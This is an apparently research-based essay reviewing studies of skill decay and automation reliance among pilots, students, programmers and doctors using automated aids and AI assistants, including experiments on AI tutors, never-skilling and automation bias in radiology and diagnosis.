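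The pilots evidently remembered how to work the equipment. They made mistakes because they did not keep checking the chart to see where they were and what came next. The computer normally keeps track of this for them.

Casner and colleagues also secretly disabled the alerts for three instrument faults, then created the faults. The pilots nearly always noticed that something was wrong, but they often failed to follow it up.

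| Fault | Noticed a problem | Checked other instruments | Identified the fault | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging | 100% | 69% | 81% | 75% left their assigned altitude |
| Heading indicator off | 94% | 63% | 56% | 38% left their assigned heading |
| Airspeed unreliable | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% set off the stall warning |

When the altimeter lagged, the flight director still gave usable guidance, but three-quarters of the pilots ignored it and followed the faulty altimeter. All five pilots who did not look at another altimeter left their altitude. During the airspeed fault, half of the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times, and one did so 13 times. Pilots who had practised puzzling instrument readings in their airline's regular training did no better, perhaps because airlines rehearse the same few faults.

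None of this measures a decline directly, because nobody had tested these pilots before they began using the automation, and no comparison group still navigated by beacon. Error rates are also hard to compare across such different tasks, since missing a speed in 12 of 32 cases is as frequent as missing a heading in 6 of 16. The strongest evidence of a difference is the kind of mistake the pilots made. Pilots who strayed while flying by hand usually knew what they were trying to do, whereas the pilots who never began their descent had lost track of the plan.

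### Pilots whose minds wandered

About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the task at hand, about the flight more generally, or about something else. With the autopilot on, they were thinking about something else 20% of the time. This fell to 12% when they flew by hand with the flight director and 7% without it.

Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (r = 0.56) and set off the stall warning more often during the airspeed fault (r = 0.76). Mind wandering was not linked to hand-flying errors. Casner and colleagues think pilots keep their navigation skills if they follow along while the computer works, and lose them if they let it run and think about other things. If so, two pilots with the same aircraft and the same hours could end up with very different skills.

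This would fit the idea that mental rehearsal protects a skill. But the researchers measured wandering thoughts and errors in the same session, so a simpler explanation is that pilots who were distracted that day made more mistakes without having lost any skill. With 16 pilots, the correlation for navigation could be anywhere between roughly 0.1 and 0.8. To find out whether inattention comes before the loss of skill, researchers would need to follow pilots for years and record how closely they monitor the automation.

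### Recent practice and precise flying

Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, seem to contradict the finding that hand-flying skills last. They had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand, without the flight director, and measured how far each strayed from the ideal path. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, flew less precisely than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted precision better than total flying hours or years since flight school.

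*A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers. In the previous 30 days, the captains had landed an aircraft themselves 3.4 times on average, and the first officers 16.6 times. In the simulator, seven captains (26%) went outside the limits pilots must stay within to keep their licence, compared with two first officers (7%).

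The captains were also 20 years older on average and flew a much heavier aircraft. In 2016, Haslbeck and Hoermann reduced the age problem by including captains and first officers from both fleets. The largest difference was still between long-haul and short-haul pilots, so age and rank are unlikely to explain it. Aircraft type still could, because the two fleets presumably flew different aircraft.

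Both findings can be true because the studies used different standards. Casner and colleagues counted a pilot as off course only when the needle reached the end of its scale. Haslbeck and colleagues recorded every deviation and used a stricter limit partway along the scale. A pilot who has become less precise could pass the first test and fail the second. Casner and colleagues describe their pilots' hand skills as somewhat rusty and recommend more practice without the flight director.

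The samples also differed. Casner's pilots volunteered, and good pilots may be more willing to let researchers watch them fly. The 2014 experiment is better evidence of how ordinary pilots perform, because the airline put the simulator session on its pilots' work schedules.

The experiments suggest that pilots who rarely fly by hand become less precise but still know what to do. This loss matters more in tasks that need more precision. A surgeon who is slightly less precise may cut a nerve, but an air traffic controller will still keep two aircraft apart if the instructions are clumsy but correct.

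### Students with a flight-planning aid

The flight management computer steers the aircraft along the route, so Casner's navigation results are partly about a machine that acts. *Cognitive skill degradation* (Volz, 2018) tested an aid that only supplied answers. At Iowa State University, Volz taught 59 students to plan flights with an E6-B, a hand-operated flight calculator, working out headings, speeds, distances, times and fuel. None had planned a flight before, and each had to complete a practice test without mistakes before starting.

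The students were asked to do five sessions, two weeks apart, and 46 of them finished. One group always used the E6-B. Another used it in the first and last sessions and a tablet version in between. The third group alternated between the two. The tablet did the calculations, and the students received step-by-step instructions for using it. They were not told which answers were right. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers, with tablet sessions in brackets.

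| Group | Week 1 | Week 3 | Week 5 | Week 7 | Week 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always by hand | 73 | 53 | 53 | 54 | 50 |
| Alternating | 75 | (90) | 45 | (95) | 47 |
| Tablet in between | 78 | (95) | (97) | (97) | 37 |

From the first session to the last, scores fell significantly more among students who had used the tablet in between than among those who had always worked by hand. Volz concludes that using the aid did not maintain the skill. But the three groups' final scores did not differ significantly. Each session had only six questions, so the gap between 50% and 37% is less than one question per student.

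All three groups also got much worse. Students who worked by hand throughout lost 20 points in the first two weeks, before some of them had practiced much. A skill learned in one session fades quickly with or without a tablet. Later practice stopped the decline but did not reverse it, probably because the students never found out what they were doing wrong. They got faster, from 12 minutes in week 3 to about 7 in week 9, but not more accurate.

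On their second attempt with the E6-B, the students who always worked by hand scored 53% after two weeks, the alternating group scored 45% after four weeks, and the tablet group scored 37% after eight weeks. This looks like ordinary forgetting, with the tablet sessions doing little or nothing to slow it. To find out whether the tablet made the forgetting worse, Volz would have needed a group that skipped the sessions between the first and last. Without one, we can say that working with the tablet was a poor substitute for practice by hand, but not that it did harm.

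The alternating group's results are more encouraging. These students worked by hand only three times, compared with five for the group without a tablet, and finished with almost the same score. They also found the work no harder at the end than at the start. The tablet group rated the last session clearly more demanding than the first and took about 10 minutes to complete it, compared with 7 for the group without a tablet. However, the alternating group did not differ significantly from either of the others in how much accuracy it lost, so we cannot tell from this experiment how often people need to practise.

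The students had nothing left to decide once the tablet gave an answer. Experienced pilots, however, told Volz in interviews for the same thesis that they let the software calculate exact figures but estimate the answer themselves, so they will notice if they have typed in a wrong number. They considered calculating and estimating hard for novices, and Volz judged these skills especially likely to fade. The experiment tested calculation directly but not whether students could spot a wrong answer on the tablet, a skill pilots would need while the aid is still working.

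### Pilots who had been away from flying

Lubold, Finseth and colleagues (2024) had 24 airline pilots fly a simulated trip from Phoenix to Los Angeles for *Cognitive Skill Degradation*, a study sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration. Eight pilots were current, eight had not flown for 6 to 12 months and eight had not flown for 12 to 24 months. Eleven of the 16 who had stopped flying repeated the simulated trip five months later.

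The pilots who had been away still understood how an aircraft behaves, knew the standard stages of a flight and remembered local details such as the terrain around Phoenix. They had most trouble with the automation. They often knew what information they wanted but not which page of the flight management system contained it. Those who had been away longest were more likely to switch on the autopilot or a related system in the wrong mode. Using an advisory system is also a skill, so an operator can lose aided as well as unaided performance.

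Pilots' ability to gather information, combine it and estimate declined more than their ability to plan, predict and communicate. For example, when a controller asked for a quicker climb, one pilot remembered that slowing down would help but not how slow was safe, and had to refuse. At the second visit, some pilots did not want to do the arithmetic and turned down a request they had accepted five months earlier. Of the five who did accept, three misjudged the climb rate they needed.

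Each group had only four pilots per aircraft type, and the researchers relied largely on what the pilots said and did rather than on test scores. Some failures had nothing to do with time away. Half of the 24 pilots wrongly programmed a holding pattern, in which an aircraft circles while it waits, and current pilots did no better than the others. Without the current pilots for comparison, a researcher could easily have mistaken these errors for forgetting.

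Several pilots also misjudged their own ability. One who had been away for more than a year reported having "the comfort and confidence but not the performance". But the pilots remembered more as the simulated flight went on, so some of the knowledge was hard to retrieve at first rather than gone. An operator who loses an aid for a whole shift might recover the same way, but one with two minutes to prevent a collision would not have time.

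Airlines cut most of their schedules during the pandemic, which provided a similar test outside the simulator. Fortune (2021) reports that Rajee Olaganathan of Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University searched a US database of incident reports for cases involving a lack of proficiency. Olaganathan found one in the eight months before March 2020 and ten in the eight months after, all of them about landings. The numbers are small, and pilots worried about being out of practice may have been more likely to mention it.

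### What carries over to advisory systems

Pilots most readily lost the ability to keep track of a changing situation, choose the next step, estimate an answer and work out why two readings disagree. Advisory systems can take over any of these tasks. A chat assistant that proposes a diagnosis selects between explanations, and a program that predicts conflicts between aircraft does some of the controller's work of picturing where each will be in ten minutes. Operators usually still do the manual work, as endoscopists do, so their manual skills are less likely to fade than they are with an autopilot.

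It is harder to say whether visual search skills fade. Casner's pilots could still scan their instruments well, but radiologists and endoscopists may not keep their ability to search as well, because a tumour can be anywhere on a scan, while instruments stay in the same place. The colonoscopy studies are more relevant to that question than any of the pilot studies.

Rates of skill loss from aviation do not apply to a radiologist who uses software, because she still practises at least part of her task. Casner's pilots had completely stopped navigating by beacon, and the meta-analyses mostly cover people who had no practice at all. Tatel and Ackerman list occasional practice as one of the factors that may slow the loss, so applying their half-life of 6.5 months to such a radiologist would probably overestimate her decline.

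The flight director is the closest thing in the cockpit to an AI adviser, because it recommends each movement and leaves the pilot to make it. Casner and colleagues think following its commands by hand probably does not give pilots enough practice at scanning their instruments. The same reasoning applies to a doctor who examines only the spots a program has marked.

Most of Casner's pilots rarely flew without the flight director, but their scanning remained reasonably good. They had learned it thoroughly before they came to depend on the aid, and on average they had spent about a quarter of their flying hours in aircraft without a flight management computer. Casner and colleagues warn that their findings may no longer apply if flight schools reduce this early training.

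## Do beginners learn the job when AI helps them do it?

A person who learns a job with AI help has no earlier skill to fall back on, unlike Casner's pilots. El Tarhouny and Farghaly (2026), in *Deskilling dilemma*, argue that this makes doctors in training especially vulnerable. Doctors learn to recognise illnesses by working through many ordinary cases, so a resident who leaves those cases to software may never develop that skill.

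A before-and-after comparison can hide never-skilling. Suppose a trainee radiologist finds 40 of 100 fractures on her own, and 65 after a year of working with software that marks them. If similar trainees without the software now find 75, she has improved, but less than they have.

A beginner is unlikely to notice the gap in her own skills. Tsim and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Cleary and colleagues in which 157 first-year medical students examined virtual patients, and at least 95% overestimated how well they had done. To find never-skilling, researchers therefore have to assign beginners at random to learn with or without AI, then test both groups without it.

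### A chatbot in mathematics lessons

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports such a trial with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students worked on practice problems and then took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam question closely resembled a practice problem.

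All the students had their textbook and notes during practice. One group also had an open chatbot built on GPT-4, and another had a guided tutor built on the same model. The tutor's hidden instructions included the correct solutions, common student mistakes, and a direction to give hints without revealing the answer.

The working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports the effects as changes from the group without AI, which give these average scores out of 100:

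| Group | Practice | Exam without help |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes only | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| With the open chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| With the guided tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

Compared with having only a textbook, using the open chatbot raised students' practice scores by 48% and lowered their exam scores by 17%. The guided tutor raised practice scores by 127% but had no clear effect on exam scores, where the result is compatible with anything from a loss of three points to a gain of two. Students who used the guided tutor seem to have learned no more than those who had only a textbook.

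Students' most common message to the open chatbot was "What is the answer?" Bastani and colleagues asked it this ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, and it answered correctly only 51% of the time, so some students may have learned wrong methods. But exam results were not clearly worse on questions where the chatbot had tended to reason badly about the matching practice problem. The researchers therefore think students learned less mainly because they copied answers instead of working them out. Models available in late 2026 would get nearly all of these problems right, but that would make copying more tempting.

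Unlike the open chatbot, the guided tutor had access to the solutions and withheld them. The trial cannot show which of these two safeguards prevented the loss.

Students with the open chatbot did not think they had learned less than their classmates, and those with the guided tutor overestimated how well they had done on the exam. A hospital that asked its trainees whether AI was helping them learn could be similarly misled.

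Students took the exam in the same session as the practice, so the trial measured what they had learned within an hour or so. Dolan (2026), in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, adds that the trial covered one subject at one school, when chatbots were still new.

### Programmers learning an unfamiliar tool

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 professional programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for running several operations at once. None of them had used it before. Everyone had written instructions and could search the web. Half also had a chat assistant based on the language model GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution if asked. Both groups had 35 minutes and were told to work as fast as they could, then took a quiz without AI.

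The AI group scored 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The paper itself reports a difference of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. With so few people, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 27 percentage points. The AI group finished slightly sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

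Shen and Tamkin took unusual care to ensure that people who were supposed to work without AI did so. In two pilot studies, a quarter to a third of the participants had used AI when they were not allowed to, so the researchers moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings.

The groups differed most on quiz questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without the assistant had made more errors during the tasks, typically three compared with one, and had to fix them on their own. Many of these errors involved the ideas that the quiz tested. The assistant's good advice may have hurt learning by preventing mistakes that people would have learned from.

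Anthropic describes the participants as "mostly junior", but more than half had been coding for at least seven years. They were new to Trio but not to programming, more like experienced controllers learning a new display than trainees in their first month. Only four of the 52 had three years' experience or less, too few to show how real beginners would do.

The researchers also watched how people used the assistant and sorted them into six groups:

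| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write all the code | 4 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it check or fix their code | 4 | 24% |

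The twelve people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, close to the 67% of those who had no AI. Using the assistant to understand the code seems to have avoided the loss, but there is little sign that it taught people more than working alone. Participants also chose how to use the assistant, so the more curious or capable programmers may have asked better questions and would have learned more anyway. People who typed out the assistant's code by hand scored about the same as those who pasted it.

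Junior developers interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) describe something similar at work. Most thought they learned less deeply with AI than by reading and trial and error. In 12 of 13 accounts, they no longer asked senior colleagues how to implement something or which library to use, because the AI had already told them. They still asked about business rules and system design. People can misjudge their own learning, as the Turkish students did, but a change in whom they ask is easier to report accurately. Asking fewer questions also gives senior colleagues fewer chances to notice that a junior has misunderstood something basic.

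### Beginners who gained

Other experiments found that AI helped people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing or carbon capture, and write an essay about it. A randomly chosen group could use ordinary AI tools, including GPT-4o. All the students then took a short test without AI, and another about a week later.

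The group with access to AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher on the first test, where the other group averaged about 56%. A week later, the AI group was still 5.1 points ahead. The first test had only five questions, so the gain on it was a third of a question per student. AI access also led to more rule-breaking on that test, though Contractor and Reyes estimate that this explains at most a modest share of the gain.

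About half of the students who used AI mainly worked with it, for example by asking it to explain concepts, while about a third had it do the work for them. Students who worked with AI still had higher test scores a week later, and they tended to write better essays without it. Students who had AI write for them produced better essays on the day, but the improvement disappeared when they wrote alone.

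Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, also found a benefit. They randomly assigned 274 people learning algebra or statistics to receive no help, help written by human tutors or help written by ChatGPT. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without help, but its gains did not differ significantly from the tutor group's.

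The medical experiment closest to this question concerns clefts, gaps in the lip or palate that affect about one baby in 700. Doctors can detect them on ultrasound before birth, but trainees see few cases. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Detecting Fetal Orofacial Clefts and Advancing Medical Education*, randomly divided 12 trainees and 12 junior radiologists between ordinary and AI-supported training. In each of four rounds, the participants studied 20 cases and then diagnosed 300 others without AI. Of those 300, 200 were the same in every round and 100 were new.

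On the new cases, junior radiologists averaged 97.1% over the four exams with AI-supported training and 95.8% without it, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Trainees averaged 90.9% with it and 89.5% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the repeated cases, trainees with AI-supported training led by five points in the first exam, but by the fourth both groups scored 89.0%. The AI may have helped trainees at first without making them better in the end, although six people per group is too few to be sure.

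The results are more favourable for average sensitivity, which measures how reliably the trainees recognised each condition. The AI-trained trainees stayed ahead on this measure in all four exams. But the average seems to give equal weight to healthy babies, cleft lip alone, and cleft lip with cleft palate. Only six of the 200 repeated cases had cleft lip alone, so one more correct answer among them would raise a trainee's average by more than five percentage points.

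The study tested AI as a teaching aid rather than as a source of advice during work. Both groups saw the correct diagnosis with every training case, and the AI group also saw the software's boxes around the important structures and its suggested diagnosis. Over the four rounds, each person studied 80 cases this way and diagnosed 1,200 without help. A trainee who always works with the software would not get that unaided practice.

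People cite two other studies as evidence of upskilling, but both need careful reading. In *Upskilling or deskilling?*, by Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues, eight Italian radiology residents scored disease severity on 150 chest X-rays without AI, with AI on request, and with AI built into the process. With AI support, they made smaller errors and agreed with one another 22% more. They also resisted the AI's mistakes when these were large enough. But these gains show how residents performed with AI's help, and people who see the same suggestion will tend to agree more even if they learn nothing from it.

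The customer-support study mentioned earlier, *Generative AI at Work* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, 2025), is stronger evidence of learning because its agents kept some of their gain during AI outages, when they had to answer customers without suggestions. However, the main measure was how many problems agents solved per hour, and an agent could get faster by learning good phrases without getting better at working out unusual problems.

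| Study | Was the final test unaided? | When was it? | Result compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, open chatbot | Yes | Same session | 5.4 points lower |
| Bastani and colleagues, guided tutor | Yes | Same session | No clear difference |
| Shen and Tamkin | Yes, with screen recording | Minutes later | 15 to 17 points lower |
| Contractor and Reyes | Yes | About a week later | 5.1 points higher |
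| Zhang and colleagues, new cases | Yes | After each of four training rounds | 1.3 points higher for junior radiologists, no clear difference for trainees |
| Savardi and colleagues | No, the gains were with AI on | During use | Smaller errors |
| Customer support | Yes, during outages | During employment | Part of the gain remained |

### Why some learners gained and others lost

Shen and Tamkin's study and Contractor and Reyes's study both let people use GPT-4o as they liked, but got opposite results, probably because the AI took over different steps. The programmers' quiz tested whether they could understand and debug code, which many of them had left to the assistant. The undergraduates' test covered facts and concepts, while the AI had taken over some of their writing. They spent 12% less time writing and 10% more time reading and searching for information.

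If that explanation is right, a trainee radiologist could let AI type her report and use the time to look at more scans, but she would learn less if it found the fractures for her. However, the experiments also put different pressure on participants. The programmers were told to hurry and received a flat fee, whereas the students were told to study as they would for a normal assignment and their pay depended on their performance. A busy ward is probably more like the programmers' experiment.

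Learners also seem to learn more when they try to answer first. The clearest evidence is the chess-club experiment, in which players improved less when they could press a button for the best move. The guided mathematics tutor likewise left students to finish the problem themselves. But Zhang's participants saw the correct diagnoses during training and did not fall behind. Learners may not have to attempt every example before seeing the answer, as long as they later work through enough cases alone.

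The speed of feedback can also explain why AI harmed learning among programmers but helped it among doctors. A programmer working without AI finds out within seconds that her code does not run, so an assistant that prevents errors also removes useful feedback. A doctor who misses a cleft gets no such quick correction and therefore has more to gain from a good second opinion.

Beginners need AI advice to be correct because they are poor at spotting errors. Tsim and colleagues describe an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which misleading AI explanations made medical students less accurate than students who received no explanation. The misled students' confidence also no longer matched their accuracy. A beginner who learns a false rule this way has been mis-skilled, and may be harder to help than one who knows she has a gap in her knowledge.

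The timing of the test could change these results, but it is unclear in which direction. In Baker's joystick experiment, the harm from guidance appeared only after six weeks. Bastani and colleagues found harm almost at once, as did Shen and Tamkin. That early harm might grow, as the guidance hypothesis suggests, or disappear after a few more days of practice. Contractor and Reyes found that about three-quarters of the gain in test scores lasted a week, which is encouraging, but we can infer little from it about a residency of several years.

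*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis of university studies, found no significant difference in learning outcomes between shorter and longer periods of AI use. This does not settle whether students retain what they learn, because how long they use AI is different from how much time passes between their last practice and the test.

### From classrooms and code to wards and control rooms

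The results from mathematics and programming apply most directly to chat assistants that can do a whole mental task, such as proposing a diagnosis or writing a patient note. A resident can ask for the answer just as the students did. Tsim and colleagues cite a recent survey of doctors in specialist training in which 85.5% used AI tools for work such as clinical decisions and academic writing, while 97.1% had no formal instruction in AI. Many trainees are therefore presumably using something closer to the open chatbot than to the guided tutor.

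Software that only marks a suspicious spot leaves more of the task to the trainee, so we should expect smaller losses overall but larger ones in visual search. There is too little evidence from hospitals to test this. El Tarhouny and Farghaly describe systematic evidence on AI-related deskilling in healthcare as limited, and the colonoscopy studies of less experienced doctors were very small.

Training for a safety-critical job also lasts years, so a trainee who learns a little less each day may have time to catch up if she regularly works without the aid and a senior colleague asks her to explain her reasoning. If the aid is always on, the small losses could add up. Supervision may also be weaker than it seems because, as El Tarhouny and Farghaly point out, trainees often know more about the technology than the doctors who supervise them.

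An employer could easily mistake better performance with AI for faster learning. The trainees whose work improves most with an assistant could be the ones who learn least from it. Shen and Tamkin note that in several kinds of work, less experienced people gain the most from AI while they are using it. In the Turkish trial, AI likewise narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker students during practice, but the gap returned in the exam. Contractor and Reyes found that students with higher grades tended to learn more from AI than those with lower grades.

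These experiments resemble work in control rooms less than work in hospitals. The students and programmers knew they had a problem to solve, but a controller also has to notice one developing among aircraft that are mostly safe. A trainee who always has a conflict alert could learn to separate two aircraft very well once it goes off, but get little practice at seeing the conflict coming. Because real conflicts are rare, she and her instructor would learn little from ordinary shifts about whether she can spot one unaided. They would have to use a simulator with the alert switched off.

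## How reliance becomes a habit, and whether the form of advice can prevent it

The Finnish accountants stopped examining their tax reports because the software kept getting them right. Checking a good aid less often can be sensible, but operators then risk relying on it out of habit when it is wrong, or after an update has made it worse.

### How checking declines

Suppose a radiologist starts working with software that marks suspicious spots. For the first few weeks she searches every scan herself and then compares her findings with the marks. They nearly always agree, so her own search seems a waste of time. She begins to search only the difficult scans, later just glances beyond the marks, and eventually looks at the marks first without ever having decided to. Each shortcut saves her a minute immediately, but a tumour she missed may not come to light for two years.

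Checking less also hides the evidence that would persuade her to check more. Trattner (2026), in *Verification Learning Theory*, models how people judge an assistant's reliability. Someone who starts out expecting a reliability of ρ₀, and has since seen *m* correct verdicts out of *n*, estimates it as

(κρ₀ + *m*) / (κ + *n*),

where κ is the number of cases that the starting figure is worth to them. Suppose the radiologist has heard that her software is right 90% of the time and gives this figure the weight of 20 cases. Over the next 100 scans the software makes ten mistakes. If she learns of all ten, her estimate stays at 90%. If she catches two and takes the other eight for correct advice, it rises to about 97%.

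In Trattner's model, people check less as their opinion of the assistant rises and more when they are confident in their own ability. An operator whose skill is fading may therefore have a second reason to stop checking, if their confidence fades too. The model assumes that a correct explanation follows every case and reveals every error, which seldom happens in a hospital. Trattner has run the model only in simulations.

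A third reason is that unaided work starts to feel harder. Liu and colleagues suggest that people who get answers within seconds come to expect tasks to take less time. Doing a task alone then seems like more effort, which makes asking more attractive the next time. People who always ask also never find out what they could have managed alone.

The standard account of complacency and automation bias is a 2010 review by the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. They concluded that operators, both experts and novices, become complacent mainly when other tasks compete for their attention. Operators with automation bias may miss a problem because the aid did not flag it, or act on wrong advice. They argued that attention plays a part in both errors, since an operator can have the contrary evidence on the screen and not look at it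 properly. Researchers have since tested whether the same thing happens with AI advice, mostly in medicine.

### A sensible policy or a habit

Relying on an aid without checking it can be the right decision. If the advice is wrong in a share *e* of cases, a check catches a share *d* of those errors, and an error that slips through costs *L*, then checking is worthwhile when

*e* × *d* × *L* > the cost of the check.

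An office program might be wrong once in 200 cases, with each error taking 100 minutes to fix. If a check takes one minute and catches half of the errors, it saves an average of a quarter of a minute of repair work per case, so it isn't worth the time. If an update makes the program wrong once in 20 cases, checking saves two and a half minutes per case and is worth doing. A missed tumour does far more harm than the loss of 100 minutes, so a radiologist should keep checking even a very reliable program.

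If an update makes the program worse, an operator who accepts its advice as a policy will start checking again once she knows. But she will go on accepting it if doing so has become a habit, because seeing the advice on the screen is enough to make her act on it. Policy and habit are hard to tell apart by observation, since an operator who never checks may not have noticed the change. To distinguish them, a researcher would have to tell her that the program has got worse and see whether she starts checking.

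Most experiments on overreliance show that people accept wrong advice. People can do this on their first day with a new aid, so these experiments do not show that reliance has become a habit.

### Experiments with wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast scan looks. The radiologists believed that a new AI system was suggesting a rating for each scan, but the researchers had written the suggestions themselves. They made the first ten correct so that the system would seem credible, and made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

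| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the advice was right | Correct ratings when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the advice was wrong. Real programs make far fewer errors than 12 in 40, and no patient depended on the result, so Sánchez warns against using these figures to estimate the effect in ordinary screening. Because the radiologists had a suggestion for every scan, we can't tell how they would have rated the same scans alone, and the gap between the columns combines the harm from wrong advice with the benefit of right advice.

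Other experiments did measure unaided performance. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnosis study with 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered accuracy below its unaided level. Trattner cites an experiment by Shaw and Nave in which correct AI advice raised accuracy by about 25 percentage points and wrong advice lowered it by about 15. With effects of that size, advice improves average accuracy if it is right more than 37.5% of the time, so people can show clear automation bias and still be more accurate on average with the aid.

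Knowing about automation bias does not make people immune to it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which 44 physicians with 20 hours of AI literacy training worked through six written cases and could consult a language model whenever they wished. The researchers planted serious errors in the model's advice on three of the cases for one randomly chosen group, which reasoned less accurately than the other physicians.

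*Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), KAUST's announcement of a talk on the research, puts the loss at 14 percentage points relative to unassisted physicians. But according to the trial's abstract, the comparison group had error-free AI advice, so part of the 14-point difference may come from the help that group received. Sánchez adds that every participant had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

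Bad advice from a person may do as much damage as bad advice from a machine. Sánchez describes an experiment in which researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice and attributed it either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice reduced the physicians' accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. This suggests that automation bias is partly an ordinary tendency to defer to an adviser who seems competent.

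All these experiments measured how people responded to wrong advice over a limited set of cases, so they show automation bias but don't show that reliance became a habit. The ten correct suggestions at the start of the mammography experiment may have built trust in the system, but every radiologist saw them, so we don't know whether they made a difference.

### What repeated use has shown so far

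Liu and colleagues tested whether a short period with AI makes people give up sooner when they lose it. In the first experiment, participants worked on 12 fraction problems, and some of the participants had a chat assistant that already had the solutions. The assistant then disappeared without warning, and everyone worked on three more problems alone. The second experiment repeated this with better controls, and the third used reading comprehension. The table gives the results for the final three problems.

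| Experiment | People | Solved after using AI | Solved without ever having AI | Skipped after using AI | Skipped without ever having AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeated | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded participants who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with the assistant could reach three by copying. The second experiment selected participants with a test they took before the assistant appeared. The gap in solved problems was then much smaller, and the difference in skipping could be due to chance.

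In the second experiment, 61% of the people with the assistant said they had used it mainly to get answers. When they later worked alone, they solved 65% of the problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who had never had the assistant. People chose how to use it, so the groups may have differed in other ways, although their scores on the earlier test were similar.

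So far, these effects have been shown only in the short term. Each experiment took about 15 minutes, and the unaided problems followed immediately. Participants received the same pay whether they solved a problem or skipped it, unlike a doctor with a difficult patient. Liu and colleagues did not offer the assistant again, so they could not see whether people had become quicker to ask for it.

Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, varied the penalty for asking for help. They had 124 adults work out the order of six objects from five logical clues. Participants completed a round without help, spent 20 minutes on more puzzles, then completed a final round without help. During the 20 minutes, one group had no help, and the other two could click a button to reveal the correct position of one object. A solved puzzle earned one point, and each click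 deducted 0.1 points in one group and 0.18 in the other.

People asked for help 6.7 times on average at the low price and 3.3 times at the high price. The difference is in the expected direction but could be due to chance, partly because many people never asked. In the final round all three groups were equally accurate, but the low-price group took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for people who had never had help and 87 for the high-price group.

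How long people thought before asking for help predicted their improvement better than how often they asked. For an average participant, one more minute of independent work out of the 20 was associated with about 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% faster answers in the final round. Wu and colleagues did not assign people to think for longer, so more determined people may have both thought longer and improved more. The experiment shows that cheap help may slow learning within an hour, but not that it forms a habit, because the price stayed the same for each person and the button was gone in the last round. It would have been better evidence of a habit if people had kept clicking after the price went up.

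The longest of these studies lasted a month. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, had 67 people judge whether news headlines and their pictures were real or fake. In each of three sessions, two weeks apart, participants judged four items alone, discussed them with a chatbot, and then judged new items alone. Discussing items with the chatbot raised accuracy on them by about 21 percentage points.

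From the first session to the last, accuracy on the new items at the end of each session fell by 15.3 points. Accuracy at the start of each session, before people had talked to the chatbot, fell by only 6.8 points, which could be due to chance. If people had lost the skill, both scores should have dropped by similar amounts. Rani and colleagues think the larger drop came at least partly from fatigue or from depending on the chatbot a few minutes earlier. They had no group that did the same task without AI, so boredom or harder items could also explain some of the larger drop.

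People agreed with the chatbot more as the month went on. The share of their messages containing phrases of agreement rose from 20.9% in the first session to 28.5% in the last, while signs of independent thinking stayed at about 7%. This could be the start of a habit, but it could equally be a sensible response to a very reliable adviser, because the researchers had removed every item that the chatbot got wrong in testing.

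The fraction experiment in *Designing Against Deskilling* produced a result that looks more like a habit. People who had asked the assistant for a complete answer to one problem did so again on the next about 70% of the time. However, some people, especially those with little confidence in their own ability, asked for answers far more often than others from the beginning. Stable differences between people accounted for 82% of the remaining variation in the researchers' model, so most of the repetition probably comes from these differences, and little from a habit formed over the ten problems.

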